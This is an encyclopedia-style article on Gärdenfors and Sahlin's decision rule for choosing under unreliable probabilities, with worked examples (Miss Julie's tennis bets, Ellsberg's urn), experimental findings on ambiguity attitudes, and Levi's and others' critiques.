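# Gärdenfors and Sahlin's decision rule for unreliable probabilities

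## Why equal probabilities may call for different bets

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's decision rule is a proposal in decision theory for how to choose when outcomes are uncertain and some of a person's probability estimates rest on much better information than others. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, philosophers at Lund University in Sweden, published it in 1982. Roughly, the decision maker sets aside the probability distributions that have too little information behind them, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the remaining distributions is highest. The rule is an alternative to the older, simpler view that a rational person has exactly one probability distribution and acts on it, however little information supports it.

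### One distribution for everything

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the options, the states of nature and the utilities. A state of nature is a way the world might be that affects the outcome of an option, such as a particular player winning a match. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the decision maker. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if a certain player wins, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. If the buyer gives the player a probability of 0.5 of winning, the ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so buying it is better than keeping the money, which has a utility of 0. At a probability of 0.3, the expected utility is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, so keeping the money is better.

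Some probabilities can be found by counting. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, imagines an urn of 100 marbles, 30 red and the rest yellow, and holds that a reasonable bettor should pay up to 70 cents on the dollar for a bet on yellow. The probability that a player will win a tennis match can't be found this way. Strict Bayesianism is the view that a rational agent's beliefs still form a single probability distribution, and that the agent should use it to maximize expected utility. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, point out that in this theory a person always knows her own probabilities. Two bets with the same stakes and the same probabilities are therefore equally good, however much or little she knows about the events.

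The best-known argument for the single distribution is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in a statement with her betting quotient, in effect the price in dollars at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.02, and exactly one pays out, so she loses two cents whatever happens. If her prices are too low instead, say 49 cents each, the bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 98 cents and collects a dollar. De Finetti called such degrees of belief incoherent. According to the Dutch book theorem, any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability is open to a sure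 loss. The argument is powerful because the bookmaker needs to know so little. Every bet is fair by her own prices, and she could have worked out the loss herself.

Leonard Savage argued from preferences in a 1954 book. His sure-thing principle is that a preference between two options should not depend on states in which they have the same consequence. His example was a businessman considering whether to buy a property before an election. If he would buy knowing that one party had won, and would also buy knowing that the other had, he should buy before knowing who wins. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey this principle and a few other axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution.

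Daniel Ellsberg's three-color problem of 1961 is the standard example of choices that violate the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls win. Yet a yellow ball loses under both options in the first choice and wins under both in the second, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect either choice, and anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies p(red) > p(black), while the second implies p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and therefore p(black) > p(red).

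### Miss Julie's three matches

Gärdenfors and Sahlin answered with an example in which someone invites Miss Julie to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in match A, including their earlier results, how they play and what shape they are in, and she concludes from this that the match is even. She knows nothing about match B, not even the players' names. She has heard only that one player in match C is excellent and the other is an amateur, so the result is a foregone conclusion, but she doesn't know which player is which.

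If pressed, Miss Julie gives each player in each match a 50% chance of winning. A strict Bayesian must then say that a bet at given odds is equally good on every match. But she would bet on match A and not on B or C, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin find this perfectly rational.

The example is best read on the assumption that she may pick which player to back, or toss a coin for it. Otherwise she has a good strict Bayesian reason to decline even odds on match C, because whoever offers them may well know who the favorite is, and the offer itself is then evidence that she would be backing the weaker player. Letting her pick or toss a coin removes this reason, but she may still be reluctant to bet on match B.

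Gärdenfors and Sahlin replied that the Dutch book argument depends on Miss Julie taking either side of a bet. If she won't bet on a player at some odds, the theorem requires her to bet against that player at the reverse odds. People often decline both, and on Gärdenfors and Sahlin's account she declines because her estimates are unreliable. For match B, she might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first player wins, and at most 40 cents for the same ticket on the second player. A bookmaker would profit by buying both tickets from her for 80 cents and collecting a dollar, but she won't sell either for less than 60 cents. She gains 20 cents whether she buys both tickets at 40 cents each or sells both at 60, so the bookmaker can't guarantee that she loses.

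The reply seems right as far as it goes. The theorem does not by itself show that someone whose buying and selling prices differ must have a single probability distribution. Whether a rational person may keep such a gap remains open, and strict Bayesians have responded on this point. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a variant of the Dutch book argument in which two bets are offered in sequence. The first wins $15 if a hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second is its mirror image. Taking both yields $5 for certain, so someone who finds the probability too uncertain to risk either bet turns down a sure gain. Miss Julie could treat the two offers as a package and accept it, but then whether the second bet is acceptable depends on what she did about the first. That is odd if all that matters from then on is how the second bet turns out. Still,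 she only forgoes a gain in Elga's case, which is less alarming than the guaranteed loss in the original argument.

### Evidence that leaves the number where it was

We have different amounts of evidence about match A and match B, but the probability doesn't reflect this. Karl Popper had presented this problem as the paradox of ideal evidence. Suppose we know nothing in particular about a penny. On the subjective theory, the probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. If we then learn that a million tosses came up heads almost exactly half the time, the probability is still 1/2. If evidence is relevant to a statement only when it changes the statement's probability, the report on a million tosses is irrelevant to how the coin will land. Popper took this as an objection to subjective probability altogether, while Gärdenfors and Sahlin conclude only that a probability is separate from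 the evidence behind it.

A strict Bayesian can reasonably answer that the evidence does change some probabilities. Suppose one starts by regarding every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Heads on the next toss then has probability 1/2, but heads on both of the next two tosses has probability 1/3, because a first head is some sign of a coin that favors heads. After the million tosses, the probability of two heads is very close to 1/4. The value of a bet on a single toss, however, hasn't changed. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, as Camerer and Weber note, so only the mean of the possible biases matters for such a bet. The same holds for Miss Julie, since each of her bets is on a single match.

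The idea predates Popper. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished what evidence implies from its "weight", which Camerer and Weber describe as the information one has relative to what one could conceivably have. New evidence may raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always increases the weight. Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier written that a proper statement of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

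*Unreliable probabilities* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1988), an introduction to a set of readings, distinguishes poor backing for a probability from vagueness about one's own opinion, which is easily confused with it. Finding out exactly what probability a person assigns is a measurement problem, while unreliability concerns the quality of the information behind that probability. Someone may be quite definite that a bus strike in Verona next month has a probability of 10% and yet have almost no information about it, whereas she has all the information there is about a draw from a familiar urn.

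### How people choose

The bus strike example comes from an experiment in which Robert Goldsmith and Sahlin had subjects estimate the probability of events like this one and rate how reliable each estimate was. They then offered each subject lottery tickets on events the subject had judged equally probable, and asked which tickets the subject preferred. Subjects tended to prefer the ticket with the more reliable estimate, except at fairly low probabilities. In *The role of second-order probabilities in decision making*, Sahlin and Goldsmith (1983) summarize two such studies, with three basic types of bet, and conclude that most subjects had one of two ways of taking into account how sure they were of their estimates.

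The preference was far from universal. Ambiguity is a lack of information about the probabilities that matter to a decision. In Camerer and Weber's review of this work, about half the subjects preferred the less ambiguous event when they stood to gain and the more ambiguous one when they stood to lose. When a subject's preference changed with the probability, it usually shifted for gains from liking ambiguity at low probabilities to disliking it at high ones, and for losses it shifted the other way.

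People will also pay to avoid ambiguity. In 1964, Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson had subjects choose between pairs of urns that differed in how many red balls they might contain, and played one of the choices for a dollar. To draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls, subjects gave up on average 36 cents, or 72% of the bet's expected value, when the other urn could have anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and 14 cents, or 28%, when it could have 40 to 60. These amounts are high, but Becker and Brownson had kept only the subjects who disliked ambiguity, about half of those they screened. In the later studies that Camerer and Weber review, the premium was mostly 10% to 20% of expected value.

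Samples without such a screen are more mixed. Kahn and Sarin (1988), in *Modeling Ambiguity in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, cite a study of 274 MBA students in which 47% avoided ambiguity, 34% were indifferent and 19% sought it. They also asked 54 students how much they would pay to call a fair coin toss for an imaginary $500, and how much to call whether a thumbtack would land point up or point down. Eighteen offered more for the coin, an average of $172.37 against $60.28 for the thumbtack. Twenty-one offered more for the thumbtack, and 15 offered the same for both. The 21 may not have been seeking ambiguity. A player who can choose the side, and who thinks a thumbtack is more likely to land one way than the other, believes she has better than even odds. A strict Bayesian should therefore pay at least as much for the thumbtack as for the coin, and the 18 students who offered less for it,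 a third of the sample, did not follow that rule.

Ellsberg's problems and most later versions of them involve gains at moderate probabilities. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, ran two experiments with bets on stock indices and found a fourfold pattern: people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Models in which people always have the same attitude to ambiguity failed to fit most of the behavior.

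In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested 501 people, 289 of them on pure gains or pure losses of €20. Each chose between a bag of 100 chips with known colors and a bag with an unknown mixture. Participants picked their own winning (or losing) color before hearing anything about the task, so nobody could have rigged the unknown bag against them. A list of further choices then showed who was close to neutral.

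| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Close to neutral | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out the near-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, probability 50% | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| Lose €20, probability 50% | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| Win €20, probability 10% | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, probability 10% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

The last column shows the fourfold pattern again, though each figure is based on only 17 to 26 people. The bottom row is a bit strange, because for the whole group to reach 63%, about four in five of the supposedly neutral people must have picked the unknown bag. Still, it is hard to dispute the main finding that most people were near neutral in every condition and that a general dislike of ambiguity appeared only with the kind of bet Ellsberg used.

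The low-probability results may not concern ambiguity at all. An estimate of "around 1%" leaves far more room for the true probability to be higher than lower. When Chip Heath and Amos Tversky asked subjects about an ambiguous probability of around 0.01, 75% said the true value was higher. A person who believes this and prefers the vague bet on a gain is just maximizing expected utility. Camerer and Weber list the Goldsmith and Sahlin study among those whose data show signs of this. Heath and Tversky also found that people who knew a lot about football preferred betting on football to betting on a chance device with the same probability. A lack of information about the device cannot explain this preference, which they attributed to a feeling of competence. Miss Julie, who knows a lot about match A, might have the same feeling.

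Gärdenfors and Sahlin conceded that their rule does not explain all of the Goldsmith and Sahlin results. If a poorly backed estimate leaves a wider range of possible probabilities, the lowest expected utility over that range is lower, whether the bet involves a prize or a penalty, and at 10% as well as at 50%. Their rule compares bets by that lowest figure, so it always favors the reliable bet, which matches only two of the four cells in the fourfold pattern. Their companion article, *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), compared their theory with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Prospect theory fitted Baillon and Bleichrodt's data best.

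This evidence doesn't settle whether Miss Julie is rational, since large numbers of people may choose badly. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 49 students two written statements before they faced the three-color problem, one explaining the appeal of avoiding ambiguity and one explaining the sure-thing principle. Most found the case for avoiding ambiguity more convincing, and 80% went on to violate the principle. So the pattern is probably not just a mistake that people correct once someone points it out. The result is weaker evidence that they are right. As Camerer and Weber observe, the students may have read a poor argument for the principle, and a more forceful one might have tested their willingness to conform.

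## The decision rule step by step

Gärdenfors and Sahlin describe a choice much as a strict Bayesian does, with a list of options, a list of states of nature, and a utility u(a, s) for the outcome of option a in state s. They replace the Bayesian's single probability distribution with a set P of epistemically possible distributions, meaning all those that the agent's knowledge does not rule out. They then rank the members of P by epistemic reliability, ρ, which is how well the agent's information supports each one.

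In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Paul Weirich interprets the members of P as candidates for the objective probabilities, like those in games of chance. Someone who doesn't know the mixture of balls in an urn then has one distribution in P for every mixture she can't exclude. A distribution based on careful statistical testing is more reliable than one based on guesswork. Gärdenfors and Sahlin never define reliability precisely, but their rule only requires that the distributions be ranked by it.

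### Two steps

The agent first chooses a reliability threshold, ρ0, and keeps the distributions that reach it. Call the set she keeps P/ρ0. She then applies the maximin criterion for expected utilities, or MMEU. For each option she works out the expected utility under every distribution in P/ρ0 and notes the lowest figure. She picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

choose the a that maximizes min { Σ p(s) × u(a, s) : p in P/ρ0 }

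where the sum runs over the states s.

Suppose that Miss Julie gains 30 units of utility if she bets on a tennis player who wins, loses 20 if the player loses, and gets 0 if she declines the bet. If p is the probability that her player wins, the bet's expected utility is 30p − 20(1 − p), or 50p − 20. The rule compares the lowest expected utility with 0, so she bets only if every probability she keeps is above 0.4. In match A, where she knows a great deal, she keeps only p = 0.5. The expected utility is 5, so she accepts. In match B, where she knows nothing, she keeps 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which give expected utilities of −7.5, 5 and 17.5. The lowest is below 0, so she declines. In match C, where she knows that one player is sure to win but not which, the distributions are p = 0 and p = 1. The lowest expected utility is −20, so she declines again.

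### A cautious agent sets a low threshold

Setting a higher reliability threshold is the bolder policy in this theory, even though it sounds more careful. A higher threshold removes more distributions, which either raises an option's lowest expected utility or leaves it unchanged. A cautious agent therefore sets a lower threshold and keeps more distributions, including some supported by little information.

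Gärdenfors and Sahlin call the danger on the other side epistemic risk, the risk taken by leaving epistemically possible distributions out of account. They offer a measure of it for the case where ρ is a second-order probability, that is, a probability that a given distribution is the correct one. The risk is then 1 minus the share of total reliability that the agent keeps:

R(ρ0) = 1 − (sum of ρ over P/ρ0) ÷ (sum of ρ over P)

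As an example with invented numbers for match B, let ρ be 0.4 for p = 0.5, 0.2 for each of p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and 0.1 for each of p = 0 and p = 1.

| Threshold ρ0 | Values of p kept | Epistemic risk | Lowest expected utility | Miss Julie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | −20 | declines |
| 0.2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.2 | −7.5 | declines |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | accepts |

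In the last row she bets on players whose names she doesn't know, and by her own figures there is a 60% chance that she has thrown out the correct distribution.

A strict Bayesian who had these numbers would average them to p = 0.5 and lose the difference from match A. Gärdenfors and Sahlin prefer not to reduce the set to one distribution. But their procedure also loses information, because it ignores a distribution's reliability once the distribution is in P/ρ0. In the middle row, p = 0.25 alone determines the decision, although it has half the reliability of p = 0.5.

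Weirich separates epistemic risk from pragmatic risk, the risk of a bad outcome. Agents choose how much epistemic risk to take when they choose ρ0, but they can't choose how much pragmatic risk to take, because MMEU always ranks options by their lowest expected utility. A bolder person can therefore act on her boldness only by discarding distributions.

### Ellsberg's urn

The rule reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-color problem. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so red has a probability of 1/3, black has some probability x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has 2/3 − x. Suppose the prize has a utility of 1, winning nothing has a utility of 0, and the agent keeps every value of x.

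- A bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever x is.
- A bet on black has an expected utility of x, which is lowest at 0.
- A bet on "red or yellow" has an expected utility of 1 − x, which is lowest at 1/3, when there are no yellow balls.
- A bet on "black or yellow" has an expected utility of 2/3 whatever x is.

So the agent prefers red (minimum 1/3) to black (minimum 0), and "black or yellow" (minimum 2/3) to "red or yellow" (minimum 1/3). These choices violate the sure-thing principle because the rule compares minimums. When yellow also wins, the chance of winning the bet on black no longer depends on the unknown mixture, while the chance of winning the bet on red now does.

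If the agent keeps only the even distribution, x = 1/3, the four values are 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so she is indifferent within each pair. The pattern Ellsberg described therefore requires a threshold low enough to include some uneven mixtures.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. Many also still preferred red after one red ball was removed, though Ellsberg expected everyone to switch at some point as the number of red balls fell. If the agent keeps every possible mixture, MMEU never produces that switch, because the lowest expected value of a bet on black is 0 and red is therefore better even with a single red ball among 60 others. An agent who keeps only the mixtures with at least 20 balls of each unknown color switches when fewer than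 20 red balls are left. This is much more believable, but the switching point depends entirely on the chosen threshold.

### No information and full information

With no information at all, P contains every distribution over the states, and none is better supported than another. No threshold can separate them, so the agent keeps them all, since dropping them all would leave her nothing to calculate with. An expected utility is a weighted average, so it is never lower than the utility of the option's worst outcome, and it equals that utility under the distribution that makes the worst state certain. An option's lowest expected utility is therefore the utility of its worst outcome. MMEU then becomes the classical maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best.

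With full information only one distribution remains, so each act's minimum expected utility is its expected utility, and MMEU becomes expected utility maximization. An agent without full information can get the same result by setting ρ0 so high that only one distribution remains. On Weirich's reading, Gärdenfors and Sahlin allow this but think it usually means taking an extreme epistemic risk.

Because the rule becomes maximin at one extreme, it shares maximin's difficulty about how to divide up the states. Suppose someone must choose between 40 units for certain and a ticket that pays 100 or nothing. If she guesses that the ticket has an even chance of winning, she might treat it as a single outcome worth 50 and take it. If she instead treats "the ticket wins" and "the ticket loses" as separate states, and has no information about them, the ticket's lowest expected utility is 0 and she takes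 the 40. Weirich's remedy is to require basic outcomes, whose utilities stay the same however finely one divides the states. That seems right, since the utility of 50 in the first version depended on an unreliable probability.

### Earlier rules of the same kind

Gärdenfors had already stated the maximin criterion for expected utilities in *Forecasts, decisions and uncertain probabilities* (1979). He used it with probability intervals to explain why a decision based on a forecast is better than one based on a guess. His argument assumed that the intervals were known with certainty, and he admitted that it was therefore only approximately valid. He also found little agreement about how to measure the weight of evidence. The 1982 theory does not need certain intervals, because the agent decides which distributions to leave out and takes a risk in doing so.

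Economists and statisticians had similar ideas before that. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a "generalized Bayes-minimax principle", which takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions. In decision theory he is better known for a criterion that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. Neither that criterion nor Wald's maximin can explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because all four bets have the same worst payoff and the same best one. Both rules suit complete ignorance, but people facing the urn know that a third of the balls are red.

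Ellsberg built on this principle and on work by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. He assumed that a person has a best estimate of the probabilities as well as a set of distributions that still seem reasonable, and scored each option by

w × (expected utility by the best estimate) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected utility over the reasonable set)

where w is the person's confidence in the estimate. Ellsberg also wrote this weight as ρ, but it is one judgment about all of the person's information, whereas Gärdenfors and Sahlin's ρ grades each distribution separately. He set the utility of the prize at 6 and took the even mixture as the best estimate.

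| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Index at w = 1/4 | Index at w = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both weights lead to the usual choices, but the gaps narrow as confidence grows. Ellsberg thought the worst case should almost never be the only consideration, because a person who looks at nothing else ignores the probability judgments she does have evidence for.

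Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, Ellsberg's index equals the lowest expected utility over a smaller set of distributions, formed by moving every reasonable distribution part of the way toward the best estimate. At w = 1/4, each moves a quarter of the way, so the possible number of black balls runs from 7.5 to 52.5 instead of from 0 to 60. MMEU over that range gives the 0.5 and 2.5 in the table. An agent who follows Ellsberg and one who follows Gärdenfors and Sahlin can therefore make all the same choices, although they arrive at the set in different ways.

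Ellsberg also pointed out that a rule like his favors familiar policies, even quite risky ones, over innovations because the familiar policies' risks are better known. MMEU has the same tendency whenever there is little evidence about the new policy.

### Deriving the set from preferences

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler arrived at MMEU by starting with a person's preferences and asking what these must be like for her to behave as if she were applying the rule. In their model, she chooses between acts, each of which gives her a lottery with known chances in each state. Acts can be mixed. A half-and-half mixture of acts f and g gives her, in every state, an even chance of f's lottery or g's.

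Four of their six axioms are fairly standard. First, the person can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. Second, her preferences have no sudden jumps. Third, if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g. Fourth, she is not indifferent among all acts. The other two axioms are specific to this kind of theory.

Certainty independence says that a decision maker should prefer f to g exactly when she prefers f mixed with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state, to g mixed with that act in the same proportion. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) explains that such a mixture only changes the scale on which she measures expected utility. The classical independence axiom demands the same for mixtures with any act, and the urn shows why someone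 might reject it. If any split between black and yellow balls is possible, bets on black and on yellow both have a lowest expected utility of 0, so she is indifferent between them. If each is then mixed half and half with the bet on yellow, the yellow bet is unchanged, but the black bet now has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. She therefore prefers the mixed bet to the yellow bet, although independence requires her to remain indifferent.

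Under the uncertainty aversion axiom, if a decision maker is indifferent between two acts, she must find hedging with a mixture of them at least as good as choosing either one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, or priors, such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The preferences also determine the set uniquely. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its own boundary. Neither condition restricts MMEU much. The expected utility under a weighted average of distributions is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A set therefore gives the same values as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it.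 Miss Julie's three distributions for match B are equivalent to the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75. Her two for match C are equivalent to the interval from 0 to 1, so the rule treats a match that one player is certain to win, though she doesn't know which, the same as a match about which she can rule out nothing.

Hedging creates a problem for the tennis example. If Miss Julie tosses a fair coin to decide whom to back in match B, her chance of winning is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. If she counts the toss as part of the option, the bet is worth 5, just as in match A, and she should take it under MMEU. The rule explains her reluctance only if she must choose a player without the coin, or if she reconsiders the bet after the toss.

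The theorem gives MMEU a foundation comparable to the one Savage gave expected utility, but it covers only the second of Gärdenfors and Sahlin's two steps. It includes no reliability ranking or threshold. The set of probabilities is whatever fits the person's choices, and Gilboa and colleagues stress that it need not match the probabilities her evidence allows. Someone who watched Miss Julie bet could work out that she acts as if p lay between 0.25 and 0.75, but not whether she had good evidence for those limits or was simply willing to ignore everything outside them.

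### When the worst case is too cautious

Gilboa and colleagues also give a case in which the rule looks extreme. An act yields 1 unit of utility in every state except one, where it loses, say, 0.01. The alternative is 0 for certain. If the person has no information about the states, she should take the 0 under MMEU, although the act has a negative expected utility only under distributions that give the bad state a probability above 99%. If she has some evidence against those distributions, the threshold can remove them, but otherwise it removes either all the distributions or none.

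Gärdenfors and Sahlin admitted that MMEU can be too cautious, and appealed to levels of aspiration, roughly the result a person hopes to achieve. Weirich notes that a level of aspiration can shift the point separating gains from losses. Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought such effects called for a closer look at utilities, but they left the adjustment for later work.

Betting on match B can be the right choice under MMEU if we keep the rule and change the utilities. Suppose Miss Julie needs the 30 units tonight, and anything less is as bad for her as losing 20. Declining the bet is then worth −20 instead of 0. The bet's lowest expected utility is still −7.5, so under MMEU she should now bet.

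## Disputes over what it is rational to choose

The philosopher Isaac Levi replied to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's article in the same journal issue, in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (1982). Levi also rejected strict Bayesianism and welcomed their rejection of it. But he thought it was a confusion to grade credences by reliability, and he objected to a rule that lets people choose options that are not best under any credence.

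### Can a credence be more or less reliable?

A chance is an objective probability, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, and a claim about a chance is true or false whatever anyone believes. A credence is a degree of belief that someone uses to compute expected utility. Levi held that credences are neither true nor false. On his view, a person who is undecided about which credences to use isn't wondering which of them is correct, so she can't regard one as more likely to be correct than another.

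Suppose Miss Julie is torn between a credence of 0.9 and a credence of 0.1 that player 1 will win match C, and treats them as rival hypotheses. She should then give some probability to each, say x to the first and 1 − x to the second. If she became certain that 0.9 was right, she would believe to degree 0.9 that player 1 will win, and likewise for 0.1. By the rules of probability her credence now is

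0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

At x = 0.5 this is 0.5, and at x = 0.75 it is 0.7. Either way she has a single number to act on, as strict Bayesians require. Worse, it is a number she had ruled out, since she considered only 0.9 and 0.1 possible. She avoids that result only if x is 0 or 1, in which case she was never undecided. Savage had reported a similar argument in 1954 and credited it to Max Woodbury.

She might say that she is undecided about x as well. Levi answers that the averaging then starts again one level up. She can postpone it indefinitely only by allowing every possible x, every distribution over those values, and so on. But if she allows every x, she can't rank the two credences by reliability, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule requires.

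A more modest solution is to treat ρ as only a ranking, which is all the rule needs. If Miss Julie holds only that 0.9 is more probable than 0.1, then x can be anything above 0.5 and her credence anything from 0.5 to 0.9. This range is no longer a single number, but it is not the pair she started with either, and it excludes 0.1 although she set no threshold. So the ranking should not be by probability, and it is hard to say what else it could be by. Cattaneo, in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, notes that ρ has no clear interpretation or mathematical form. In similar models, some theorists have used a probability, and others a "possibility measure", whose grades need not add up to 1.

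Sören Halldén raised the same worry in *Weight of Evidence*. The surer we are of an estimate, the more we will stake on it, and a ranking of stakes looks very much like a ranking of probabilities. Sahlin had objected that nobody can settle a bet on whether a probability is 0.3, so such a bet may never pay out. Halldén replied that scientists test probability claims all the time, and that people can imagine the stakes well enough.

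Halldén still denied that the two levels can always be reduced to one number. In his example, a surgeon tells a patient that about 1% of people die in a certain operation, then adds that techniques have improved lately, or that the local surgeon has never performed it. The second remark adds new evidence that corrects the first figure, so averaging the two would make no sense. This describes well how people talk about reliability, but it doesn't fully answer Levi's argument, in which Miss Julie's evidence stays fixed.

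The most promising repair is to read the distributions as possible chances, as Weirich does. Miss Julie can then be unsure which chance is the real one, and ρ can represent her credence about that without contradiction. But uncertainty about chances is not by itself a reason to give up strict Bayesianism. Levi imagines that a random process fixed the abilities of the players in match B, and that it was as likely to give player 1 a chance p of winning as a chance 1 − p. Miss Julie still knows nothing about these particular players, yet her credence that player 1 will win must be 0.5, as in match A. To treat match B differently, she must also lack good grounds for any one credence about the chances.

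The repair also has a drawback, because it can make someone decline a bet that is favorable by every credence she might use. Suppose that in match B any chance from 0 to 1 is possible, but Miss Julie's vague opinions about these chances limit her credence in player 1 to between 3/8 and 5/8. Someone offers her a bet that gains 7/8 of a unit if player 1 wins and loses 1/8 otherwise. By every credence in her range, the bet is worth at least 1/4. But if she applies MMEU to the chances, she must allow for a chance of 0, at which the bet is worth −1/8, so she must decline. She could exclude the extreme chances by raising her threshold, but only if she ranks them below the others.

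Strict Bayesians have a rival account of what Miss Julie knows. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, describes two soccer matches much like matches A and B with a hierarchical model, in which probabilities depend on other uncertain quantities. Each team has an unknown level of skill, and its performance on the day varies around that level. With no information about the teams, the expected difference in performance is zero, but the actual difference could easily be large. After each team has won 15 of 30 matches, the expected difference is still zero, but the actual difference is probably small. The probability of a win is 0.5 in both cases, but the estimated difference is spread more widely when nothing is known about the teams.

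Such a model also learns easily. If every bias of a coin starts out equally likely, then after 150 heads in 300 tosses the standard deviation of the estimated bias falls from about 0.29 to 0.03. Lassiter contrasts this with someone who starts with a very broad set of distributions and updates each separately. After the same tosses, some of her distributions still give heads a probability below one in ten billion, because they started out so confident that 300 tosses barely changed them. Discarding distributions that predicted the tosses badly would help, and a reliability threshold allows that.

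Lassiter admits that hierarchical models do not straightforwardly explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. Only the average probability matters for a bet on a single match, so the model can describe the difference between matches A and B but gives Miss Julie no reason to bet differently on them.

### Options that are never best

A three-option example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin illustrates Levi's other disagreement with them. It can be restated as a tennis bet. A player's probability of winning is from 0.4 to 0.6, and Miss Julie may bet against the player, bet on the player, or not bet.

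| Option | Player wins | Player loses | Expected utility at 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against | −10 | 12 | 3.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Bet on | 11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest expected utilities are −1.2, −1 and 0, so under MMEU she doesn't bet.

Levi's rule has two steps. The bettor first keeps only the E-admissible options, those that maximize expected utility under at least one probability distribution she may use. Betting against the player is best if the player's probability of winning is below 0.5, and betting on the player is best if it is above 0.5, so she keeps both options. She drops not betting because it is never best. She then compares the remaining options' security levels, meaning their worst possible results. The worst result is −10 for betting against the player and −9 for betting on the player, so she bets on the player.

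Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that not betting was intuitively the best option. Levi found that very hard to sustain, since at every probability in the range one of the bets is worth at least 1. An option can be sensible even if it can't turn out best. Insuring a house for half its value, for example, is worse than full insurance if the house burns down and worse than no insurance if it doesn't. But Levi has a stronger point here, because whatever weights Miss Julie gives the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, their average also lies in that range, and at that average she should bet.

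She doesn't know which bet to make, but she can toss a fair coin to decide. Her expected utility is then (−10 + 11)/2 = 0.5 if the player wins and (12 − 9)/2 = 1.5 if the player loses. The toss is therefore better than not betting whether the player wins or loses, and since its lowest expected utility is 0.9, she should choose it under MMEU too. As with the coin toss in match B, the verdict against betting holds only if no binding toss is available.

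Levi doubted that such a toss is always available. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks it nearly always is, because people can randomize in their heads. That seems right for most private decisions, as long as the person will stand by the result.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin replied with a serious objection to Levi's rule. If Miss Julie can't bet against the player, then betting on the player and not betting are both E-admissible, since the bet is worth −1 at a probability of 0.4 and 3 at 0.6. Not betting has the higher security level, so by Levi's rule she doesn't bet. If she is then also offered the chance to bet against the player, she switches to betting on the player. Adding an option that she turns down has reversed her choice between the other two. Economists usually forbid this, on the principle that an option chosen from a large set should still be chosen from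 any smaller set that contains it.

Levi replied that the principle holds for the best option, and that "admissible" does not mean "best". When several options are E-admissible, expected utility leaves them unranked rather than equal, and Miss Julie turns to security only because she needs some way to decide. Not betting has the highest security level in both problems, but in the larger one it is not E-admissible, so it is ruled out before security is considered.

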